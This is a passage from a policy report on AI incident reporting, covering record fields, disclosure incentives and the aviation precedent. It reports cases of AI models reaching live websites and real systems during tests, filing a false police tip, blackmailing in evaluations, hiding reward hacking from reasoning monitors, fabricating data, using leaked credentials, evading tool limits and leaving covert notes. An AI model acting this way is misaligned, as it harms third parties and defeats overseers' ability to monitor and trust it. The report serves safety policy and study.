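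| Version of the case | OECD | AI Incident Database | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | Probably a hazard | Arguably a near harm | Control incident |
| An outsider's planted text caused it | Probably a hazard | Arguably a near harm | Missed |
| The developer's filter blocked it | Perhaps a hazard | Missed in practice | Near-miss |
| It happened only in a laboratory | Perhaps a hazard | Missed | Unclear |
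| A user ordered the model to do it | Probably a hazard | Arguably a near harm | Missed |

The OECD's hazard category covers nearly everything, but it is too broad to help much in sorting reports. The agencies' definition fits the actual case best but leaves out the planted instruction, which other developers would also want to know about. A central body need not choose between them. It could ask every reporter who or what prompted the act, which limit the system crossed, what harm followed or nearly followed, and whether the affected systems were real. Anyone could then use those four answers to sort the reports by any definition they preferred, including the thresholds that particular laws set.

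### What a record needs to contain

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that inconsistent reports may be useless for statistics. It recommends a standard set of information for every incident, with allowances for the needs of particular fields. Eight entries would cover most of what an engineer at another company needs. The table's middle column gives the public account of the visa case, and the last column gives the question the engineer would probably ask next.

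| Field | The visa applications | The next question |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | An Anthropic test model | Do released versions do the same? |
| Task | Fill in a practice form | Did the instructions rule out the live site? |
| Permissions | Could open live sites and submit forms | Did a person have to approve a submission? |
| What happened | One application in May, 19 in August, none processed | How often did the form fail without this result? |
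| Detection | Discovered in late September | What did the search cover? |
| Cause | The practice form did not load | Do other errors have the same effect? |
| Fix | No live web access in internal tests | Did anyone rerun the task? |
| Confidence | Company and department both report little effect | Has an outsider read the logs? |

The fix comes from Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

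The task entry can change the meaning of an incident. On 18 July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. As in the visa case, a model submitted something it should not have to a public authority, but the two models had different kinds of task. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Haiku to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. That assignment made a false tip likely once a page with a tip form came up, and a developer could prevent a repeat by changing it. The visa model's failure is harder to fix because the model went outside a narrow assignment.

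Records also need a date for each step. Hoefer points out that the tip arrived in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, so most of the delay was in detection. A record with a single date would hide that and might lead a regulator to speed up the wrong step.

Detection deserves more space than a reporting form would usually give it, as Anthropic's own searches show. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote and did during a test, and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search, which an AI agent carried out, missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found the batch in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models,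 and it contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude's review of those found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

The count of three incidents was honest in July but wrong by September. A reader who knew what the search had covered could have seen that the number might grow. It is also worth recording that a Claude model reviewed the transcripts. That may be the only practical way to read 9.2 million of them, but other people will reasonably have more confidence in the results once someone outside the company has checked a sample.

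The entry for cause needs two parts, one for the model and one for its surroundings. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Because the four incidents share this mistake, they are weaker evidence about Claude than unrelated incidents would be, but they strongly support having developers check such connections themselves.

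Outsiders have already had trouble getting this kind of detail, which a standard form would routinely include. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anybody had noticed unusual network traffic in the test environments before 23 July, whether network logs existed and whose job it was to review them. According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered the traffic question when Casar first asked it in August.

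### Evidence that lessons carry over

A good record is still of little use to Firm B if Firm B's models fail in different ways. Some overlap in failures seems likely, because developers train their models by similar methods on much of the same public text, and they all test their agents in environments that people have to configure.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between developers. It tested 16 models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in the same invented situations. In one, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. An explicit instruction not to do such things reduced the rate,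 but not to zero. Firm A found much the same with its written instruction to spare the backups.

These situations were artificial, built so that blackmail was the obvious way out, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. The rates can't be used to estimate how often a deployed model would behave this way, but they make it hard to argue that the tendency came from one company's training.

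Real incidents also suggest overlap and give some idea of how quickly a lesson can spread. SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July 2026 and that OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* recounts that Anthropic then began checking whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. Anthropic published its three cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for months without knowing it.

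The United Kingdom had its own case within a week. On 4 August the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. An earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the worst episode, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person who maintained it. Because a public body held this information, a central body would need reports from government laboratories as well as from companies.

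OpenAI's disclosure mainly gave Anthropic a reason to check whether its own models could have reached the internet during tests. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment, whereas a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet, so OpenAI's fix would not necessarily have helped Anthropic. A lesson can therefore be useful to another developer even when the cause there is different, and a short, early warning may provide much of the benefit.

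### Penalising what a model writes

The best evidence that a technical finding can carry over concerns the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to check for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. When the reasoning mentions a shortcut, developers may be tempted to penalise the model for it.

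In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning and caught most of the cheating. When they added a penalty for reasoning that the second model flagged, the first model mostly stopped writing about cheating but still cheated a good deal, which left the second model with much less evidence to detect it.

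In October 2026 Google described the same effect in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally acting on the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that usually go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

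Anyone looking only at the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen. But the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning had become less reliable but not useless. In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the run was small and not part of any model Google released.

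The two results are more convincing together than either is alone. Two companies saw the same effect about a year and a half apart, in different models, once on purpose and once by accident. They measured it differently, so nobody can say whether it was stronger at OpenAI or at Google, but the direction was the same.

OpenAI published its warning long before Google described its accident, which suggests that sharing findings is not enough. Google's researchers may well have known the paper, but someone who knows a penalty is harmful can still connect it to the wrong text by accident. A central body could have helped by turning the finding into a check that engineers run before training begins.

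### Evidence that lessons expire

Developers replace models so quickly that some records are out of date before anyone writes them. The break-in that Anthropic found in August 2026 had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August the company had also tested Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which were involved in the other cases. A precise account of how often the early version misbehaved would by then have been mainly of historical interest, though the faulty test environment still mattered as much as before.

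A further difficulty is that repairs made by training may not work in another firm's model. Alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend, may teach it to behave well in one kind of situation but not in another. If a repair does not reliably carry over between situations within Firm A's model, Firm B has little reason to assume that it will work in a different model. Firm B might still want to know that Firm A tried it, but would have to test the repair in its own model and on more situations than the one that prompted it.

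Models also differ in ways that affect how far anyone can trust a safeguard. Cheng reports that Google's models, even weak ones, are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to. A monitor that works well on one company's models may therefore miss more on another's. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this ability than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. This is a reason to keep old records, and where possible access to old models, even after the conclusions drawn from them are out of date, because a new test may make them useful again.

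### Which findings last

On present evidence, how long a finding stays useful depends mostly on how much of it is about the model. Findings about mistakes in the model's surroundings stay useful longest. A test environment with an unnoticed internet connection is dangerous with any capable agent inside, and the agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit such errors frequently. Anthropic's decision to end live web access for internal tests should remain sound for the same reason, although tests without it may be less realistic.

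Findings about training methods probably come next. The reasoning penalty had the same effect in 2025 and 2026, and presumably will continue to have it as long as developers train models that reason in writing, but a change of method could quickly make the finding irrelevant.

Findings about tendencies vary more in how long they stay useful. The finding that a model may look for a real form when the practice one breaks is worth knowing for years, and any developer can recreate the situation and test for it. But the measured rate applies only to the version tested. A central body should therefore keep the test along with the result, and mark the result as due for checking whenever a developer releases a new model. The Hydrographic Office did something similar when it sent out notices to correct charts already aboard ships. However, a model whose training data included a published test may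 pass it without having improved.

Reassuring results should have the earliest expiry dates. Once a model has broken out of a certain kind of test environment, developers should assume that stronger ones can too. But if a model fails to break out, that is evidence about that model and the effort the testers made, and the next model may succeed. Similarly, a finding that a safeguard worked needs repeating with each new generation of models, while a finding that it failed remains a useful warning until somebody shows otherwise.

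A body with a small staff should probably begin with incidents and near-misses caused by faults in an AI system's surroundings, and with training results that a second developer has reproduced or could cheaply reproduce. It could leave most cases of deliberate misuse to the police and to the threat reports that companies already publish, and pass software vulnerabilities to whoever can fix them. The exact wording or steps someone used to defeat a particular safeguard are the least suitable for wide circulation, because an attacker can use them immediately and most other developers gain little from them once the affected company has fixed the problem.

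## Why AI developers withhold incident data and safety findings

The Admiralty could hold back a captain's pay until he sent in his remarks, but a central body for AI would need records from private companies, many of which have sensible reasons for withholding them. Developers seldom explain why they withheld a particular incident, so most of the evidence about their motives comes indirectly, from what their advisers and industry group say and from the incidents they choose to publish. Some incidents that appear to be withheld go unreported because the developer has not noticed them.

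### Lawsuits

After eight years of collecting incidents, McGregor attributes much of this withholding to liability. A plaintiff seeking damages has to show a harm, and a company's catalogue of AI incidents is a list of harms. American plaintiffs may be able to obtain it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which one side can compel the other to hand over internal documents. Engineers can learn from a good report what failed, which safeguard fell short and when staff noticed. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same report to establish what the company knew and when.

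The risk seems to be growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and the parties to roughly two thousand other lawsuits were waiting for the result. McGregor thinks American courts may also come to treat AI systems as products that can be defective.

Many companies therefore keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the purposes of incident reports without describing anything as a harm. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make a company's own products safer, but outsiders would have little to learn from. If Firm A's lawyers issued a rule that no agent may alter backup files, an engineer at Firm B who saw only the rule would not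 learn that Firm A had first tried a written instruction, which often failed.

Withholding incident data may protect a company less than its lawyers hope. Plaintiffs can ask for logs and emails as well as formal reports, and they also sue over incidents that someone else has revealed. Hugging Face announced the July break-in, and an AI safety group later sued OpenAI over it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A company with good records can at least show that it found the fault and fixed it. Liability may well be the largest obstacle to sharing, but nobody has shown this, and McGregor gives no estimate of how many reports the fear of lawsuits prevents.

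This evidence comes from the United States, and the fear may be weaker in England, where judges rather than juries decide nearly all civil cases. (The English equivalent of discovery is called disclosure.) But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and their lawyers would want to know whether a plaintiff in California could obtain a report the company had sent to a British body.

### Rivals, customers and investors

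An honest account of a failure can reveal how a company trains its models or what an unreleased model can do. Even a report without trade secrets can help a competitor avoid the same mistake. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the developers' industry body, warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear competitive disadvantage, penalties or lawsuits. This argument also serves the Forum's members by supporting lighter reporting duties for them. It is still believable, because the same companies wrote detailed rules to protect themselves when they agreed to share. Under those rules, a member may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. Such a limit would be hard to enforce once a rival's engineers had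 read the material.

Protecting trade secrets can't be the only reason developers withhold this information, though. OpenAI published its experiment on penalising a model's written reasoning, and Google described the accident in its training run, even though rivals could learn something about training methods from both accounts. Developers also replace their models so quickly that details of an old one soon lose much of their commercial value.

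Bad publicity may matter more, especially to a company that is about to sell shares. Anthropic filed papers for a share offering in late October 2026, less than three weeks after it had published the visa applications and a false tip to the police. It is unlikely to have wanted those headlines so close to the filing. However, a share offering can also encourage disclosure, because a company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors about its material risks, and they can sue if it hides one.

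Hiding an incident can also damage a company's reputation, as OpenAI found in September 2026. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites and had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day later OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It published the framework eleven days after that. Outsiders could reconstruct deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, but they have no such record of most of what happens inside a developer's test environments.

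### Regulators and antitrust law

Developers may also worry that volunteering information will lead to regulatory scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum advises governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then limit what they share. Some proposals would instead protect those who report incidents from certain penalties. In October 2026, after Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications, the White House task force called them fraudulent and said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Companies might conclude that disclosing an incident brings public criticism, or that disclosing it late would bring more.

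Antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition, is mainly a problem when developers share directly with one another. Telling a rival how an agent got out of a test is probably harmless by itself. But executives who meet regularly to discuss failures may start discussing which models to delay, and an agreement about that could be illegal.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The suit concerns the pace of development, not incident data, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against any meeting that a plaintiff could present as part of the same agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety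 talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust risk has not stopped developers from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* describes nearly a year of exchanges between competitors under rules intended to comply with antitrust law. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch by early 2027 a joint standards body without government oversight. The law probably restricts what competitors discuss more than it prevents them from talking. A central body would reduce the antitrust risk because each developer would report to it rather than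 to rivals, but it would have to remove release dates and similar commercial details before sharing anything.

### Secrecy that protects the public

Withholding details is sometimes the responsible choice. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected by the cases in its October report, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and the organisations had asked not to be named. Until the owners fixed the flaws, anyone who learned which servers Claude had run commands on might have run commands on them too.

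Security is a good reason to delay publication or send the details to fewer people, but not to withhold them from everyone. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. A developer that cites security but refuses to give the details privately to someone who can protect them probably has another motive. But a central body that stored details of every developer's unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for hackers, so a developer could reasonably ask how well the body protected its files.

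### A sharing game

These motives can keep information private even when every developer would benefit from pooling it. Suppose five developers have each learned one lesson worth $4m to each of the others. Reporting a lesson costs a developer $10m in legal risk, lost customers and staff time. (The numbers are invented.) The table shows one developer's gain in millions of dollars, depending on how many of the other four report. In the two middle columns everyone can read the reports, while in the last column only contributors can.

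| Others that report | It reports | It stays silent | It stays silent and loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 0 |

If all five report, each receives four lessons worth $16m in total, pays $10m to report and comes out $6m ahead. If nobody reports, nobody gains anything. A developer that stays silent while the other four report gains the full $16m, and whatever the others do, it is $10m better off staying silent. All five therefore stay silent, although each would prefer that all of them report, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

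Real developers deal with one another for years, which gives them a possible solution that the table omits. Each could agree to report for as long as the others did. But they would need to know when a developer was withholding reports, and a developer that reports nothing can always say that nothing happened.

Lowering the cost of reporting helps, but perhaps less than expected. Even if reporting cost only $1m, a developer would be $1m better off staying silent if all the benefit went to other companies. But small benefits to the developer could outweigh this lower cost. If it valued public credit, its staff's approval and outside help with finding the cause of the incident at $2m in total, it would report at a cost of $1m but not at $10m.

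A government could also fine companies that fail to report, but a company that expects to get away with it most of the time will discount the fine. With a $1m fine and a one-in-four chance of detection, not reporting costs $250,000 on average, so the fine outweighs only reporting costs below that amount. To outweigh a reporting cost of $10m at the same odds, the fine would have to exceed $40m. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even a company certain to be caught would lose only $1m. Some companies will obey a reporting law whatever the fine. From companies that only weigh the costs, a small fine would mostly bring in reports that cost little to make, which are likely to be about minor incidents.

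A third approach gives the pooled reports only to developers that contribute. A developer that doesn't report then gains nothing, so if the other four report, it does better to join them and gain $6m. But joining is profitable only if at least three others report, so if developers don't expect each other to join, none will. A new pool might therefore need several developers to commit at the same time. Its managers would also have to judge contributions, or a developer could get access by submitting something trivial.

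The bigger difficulty is that the clinic in the earlier example, which lost its patient records to an agent, has no lessons to contribute, and neither do most hospitals, banks and small software firms. As a compromise, a central body could give each lesson to contributors early and to everyone else later. With these numbers, contributing would pay only if early access accounted for more than $2.5m of each lesson's $4m value. At exactly $2.5m, a developer that contributed nothing would eventually get $1.5m from each of four lessons, or $6m, the same as a contributor gains after costs. The delay would therefore have to be long enough to cost non-contributing developers more than $2.5m per lesson, and customers would wait just as long for a warning they might need.

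### What outsiders can read into silence

A silent developer might still suffer if its customers assumed the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate 1981 papers. Suppose outside auditors have honestly scored the safety of five developers' models as 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Customers know that every developer has a score but not what it is, so they assume that a silent one has the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 publish their scores to show that they are better than that. The remaining three average 30, so the one with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 also publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and customers can infer that it scored lowest.

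If this worked for AI incidents, a central body would hardly need to compel disclosure. But the argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that nobody can publish a false score and that customers know every developer has a score. A $10m reporting cost would stop many developers with middling scores from publishing.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that auditors have scored only half of a large group of developers, that outsiders can't tell which half, and that every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A silent developer may be hiding a bad score or may have no score to hide, so customers who reason correctly will treat it as though it had scored about 41. A developer that scored 35 therefore does better to stay silent. The same is true of every other developer below about 41, so only those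 with higher scores have a reason to publish. If auditors had scored nine developers in ten, the cut-off would fall to about 24, because a silent developer would be more likely to be hiding a bad score.

AI incidents are closer to Dye's case. Before July 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had told the public that its agents were getting into other people's websites or systems. Anthropic had not yet searched its records and did not know about its break-ins, whereas OpenAI's later admission suggests that it knew about the wiki posts and chose not to disclose them. Outsiders could not tell which company was unaware and which was withholding information. This would have been easier if each company had regularly stated which records it had searched, for what and up to what date. Such statements would make it harder for a company to pass off concealment as ignorance, without requiring it to reveal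 any incident.

### Why a developer might not look

In Dye's model, a developer should want an audit because it can publish a good score and hide a bad one. That changes when knowing about a problem puts the developer at risk, either because a court could uncover what it knew or because a law requires companies to report the incidents they know about.

Suppose a developer can spend $1m on a search that has an even chance of finding an incident, and that finding one lets it fix a fault and save $4m. If it can keep the incident to itself, it gains $1m on average by searching, so it searches. Suppose instead that a strict law forces it to report whatever it finds, at a cost of $10m. The average saving is still $2m, but the average cost rises to $6m, which is $1m for the search plus half of the $10m for the report. A developer that cares only about money stops searching and doesn't fix the fault.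 A strict reporting law can therefore leave the public with fewer reports and fewer repairs.

With these invented numbers, cutting the cost of a report below $2m would make the search worthwhile again. A government could also require companies to search, or penalise them for incidents they should have noticed. In either case, someone would have to decide how thorough a search has to be.

The arithmetic leaves out some of the reasons developers have to look for incidents. A victim may find the incident first, as Hugging Face did. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of that break-in until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. Anthropic also widened its own search after finding the fourth break-in, which a company that preferred not to know would be unlikely to do.

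### What developers share anyway

The most organised exchange so far is private. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards;
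- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone to develop biological weapons.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and have used shared material to develop tests for dangerous requests. The Forum says the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members, but it does not describe or count these improvements, so outsiders cannot tell how large they were.

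The agreement shows that fierce competitors will share information when the topics are narrow and the recipients are few. It has the same drawback for outsiders as the contributors' pool in the sharing game, though the Forum plans to admit other leading AI companies and is exploring exchanges with governments. The agreement's categories also don't fit ordinary accidents well. Firm A's agent, which nearly deleted some backups, had not been attacked and had shown no ability to cause large-scale harm. The near-miss might count as a flaw in the model, but a busy engineer could reasonably decide that it fit none of the categories.

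OpenAI's public scheme is closer to incident reporting. In September 2026 it published a framework for disclosing misalignment, or cases where a model's actions or goals depart from what its developer intended. OpenAI considered its earlier disclosures too ad hoc, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026).

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure process. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, which OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which will usually involve other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may publish a first notice before finishing its investigation, but legal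 and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think their managers have wrongly blocked a disclosure can appeal to senior leadership.

OpenAI published six incidents with the framework:

- An unreleased model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into the summaries it kept of its own work, including directions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
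- A model searched public code for other people's leaked passwords to online services (technically, API keys). When it still could not get the company earnings data it wanted, it made the data up.
- On two occasions, models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises left messages for one another in an internal software store.
- Agents working together put a workbook on a public hosting site, despite instructions to use only local files.

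Other developers could act on some of these immediately, for example by checking whether models in supposedly separate exercises can write to the same storage. The dates are less clear. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the behaviour in the previous six months, whereas Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, eleven months before publication. Both could be right if OpenAI did not notice that incident until the spring, but a reader cannot tell whether that is what happened.

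The framework also depends on OpenAI to apply it. In ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called it a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary". If senior leaders overrule an employee, the process provides no appeal outside the company. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had acted voluntarily because the industry has no common disclosure standards, and hoped that its reports would help create some.

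Anthropic published its October report as part of an effort to describe its models' behaviour more often than it does in its periodic risk reports and the documents it issues with each new model. Besides the visa applications and the server commands, the report describes Claude bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool.

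Both companies' reports cover training, testing and internal use, with little about harm to customers. This is what one would expect if fear of lawsuits were an important motive, since an injured customer is more likely to sue than the owner of a website that received an odd form. But there may be an innocent explanation: a developer can freely read its own test logs, whereas a customer's data may be confidential and the customer may never report the problem. A central body that relied on voluntary reports would probably learn much more about incidents inside AI companies than about harm to customers such as clinics.

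### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 shows that much of a delay can have nothing to do with secrecy. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

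The police system treated the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* also dates the notice to 7 October. ABC News reported that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

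That complaint combines two delays. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police. A desire for secrecy could explain some of the nine days, although Anthropic may have needed them to work out what had happened. Secrecy could explain the 72 days only if the company had deliberately avoided looking, and there is no sign of that. Anthropic's July search covered cybersecurity tests, so it probably would not have found a form that a model had filled in during another exercise.

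Each delay has its own remedy. If the law had required developers to report an incident within three days of discovering it, the police would have learned of this one six days sooner. If Anthropic had checked each week which forms its models had submitted to real websites, the police could have learned of it about nine weeks sooner, and Anthropic could have changed the instructions before a model sent something similar elsewhere.

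Anthropic took seven months to notice its model's January break-in but published it the following month, so most of that delay was in detection too. By contrast, OpenAI knew that its agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal but waited a month to tell the government, so a duty to report promptly would have helped.

The Philadelphia police might never have learned where the tip came from if Anthropic had not investigated. The company was then publicly criticised for an incident that nobody else had noticed. A developer that never checked its logs would have avoided this criticism. The police had good reason to be annoyed, but if officials criticise only the incidents that developers find and report themselves, other developers will have one more reason not to look for them.

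## What shared reporting achieved in aviation, nuclear power, health care and cybersecurity

In the early 1970s American pilots also had good reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which directed air traffic, could punish them for breaking its rules. Aviation has since become the usual example of how to get people to report anyway, and nuclear power, health care and cybersecurity have each tried something similar. The experience of these four industries is probably the best evidence on premise 3, that a central body could obtain what developers know. In some of them, though, getting reports was easier than getting anyone to act on what was reported.

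### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner bound for Washington's National Airport diverted to Dulles in bad weather. A controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, the captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude shown on the side-view drawing on his chart. The map on the same chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a stretch of hilly country before the airport. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down but decided it did not apply. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, killing everyone on board.

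About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline, generally identified as United, had made the same early descent on the same approach and landed safely. They realised their mistake afterwards and told their company, which had recently begun accepting anonymous reports and had promised not to punish anyone over them. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and went over the approach with several of its pilots. All of them read the chart correctly, so the airline saw no need for a recommendation to the FAA. It reminded its own crews, but not TWA's, that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own descent.

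NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives this as the reason the United States needed a shared reporting system. It is a good reason, but the FAA had already heard about the danger from others. The US Air Force had questioned the rules on approach clearances in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself warned the FAA in a letter that the confusion could end in disaster. That December the FAA sent its controllers an internal notice about the misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice the following June. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had not responded to concerns that pilots and airlines had been raising for years.

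A shared system might still have saved Flight 514. A report that a particular crew had nearly hit a particular mountain is harder to ignore than a complaint about wording, and it could have gone directly to TWA's pilots. About half an hour before the crash, another pilot approaching Dulles had doubts about a similar clearance, asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely. But the organisation that could have changed the wording knew about the problem and did not act. Its inaction was a failure of premise 5, that those who receive a warning will act on it, at least as much as of premise 3.

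### Why pilots report to NASA

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment. The FAA set up its own reporting programme on 9 May 1975, but a pilot who used it would have been confessing to the agency that could suspend his licence. The FAA then arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, and agreed to pay for the system. NASA does aviation research and has no power over pilots. It took its first reports on 15 April 1976.

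Anyone can submit a report. A NASA analyst reads each one and removes details that would reveal who sent it. If the report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. NASA also publishes selected reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter.

Pilots have a selfish reason to take part as well. A report to NASA is a protected report, meaning one whose use against the reporter in enforcement or litigation is limited by law or policy. If the FAA finds out about a violation by some other route, it will waive the penalty on four conditions, which CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* sets out:

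- The pilot did not break the rule deliberately.
- The violation did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned of it or should have.

The protection is limited. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the FAA waives only the penalty and can still record the violation. According to King Air Magazine, pilots may report after every flight but can benefit from the waiver only once in five years. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the NTSB, and may disclose the full contents of those reports.

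These limits seem sensible. The ten-day deadline encourages pilots to report before they know whether the FAA has noticed anything. Because the protection doesn't cover accidents, no pilot can use it to escape responsibility for a crash. An AI scheme on the same terms would cover Firm A's near-miss with the backup files but not the loss of the clinic's records.

The terms would be less useful to an AI engineer, who usually has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal or a claim for breach of confidentiality. The engineer's employer would worry about lawsuits and rivals, and a waiver of FAA penalties does not address either concern. In a 2025 filing with the US government's budget office, NASA described its reports as coming from individuals, not businesses, although some airlines collect their crews' reports and forward them to NASA electronically. The system's success is mainly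 evidence about how to get individuals to report, while premise 3 depends on companies reporting.

### What NASA's reports have changed

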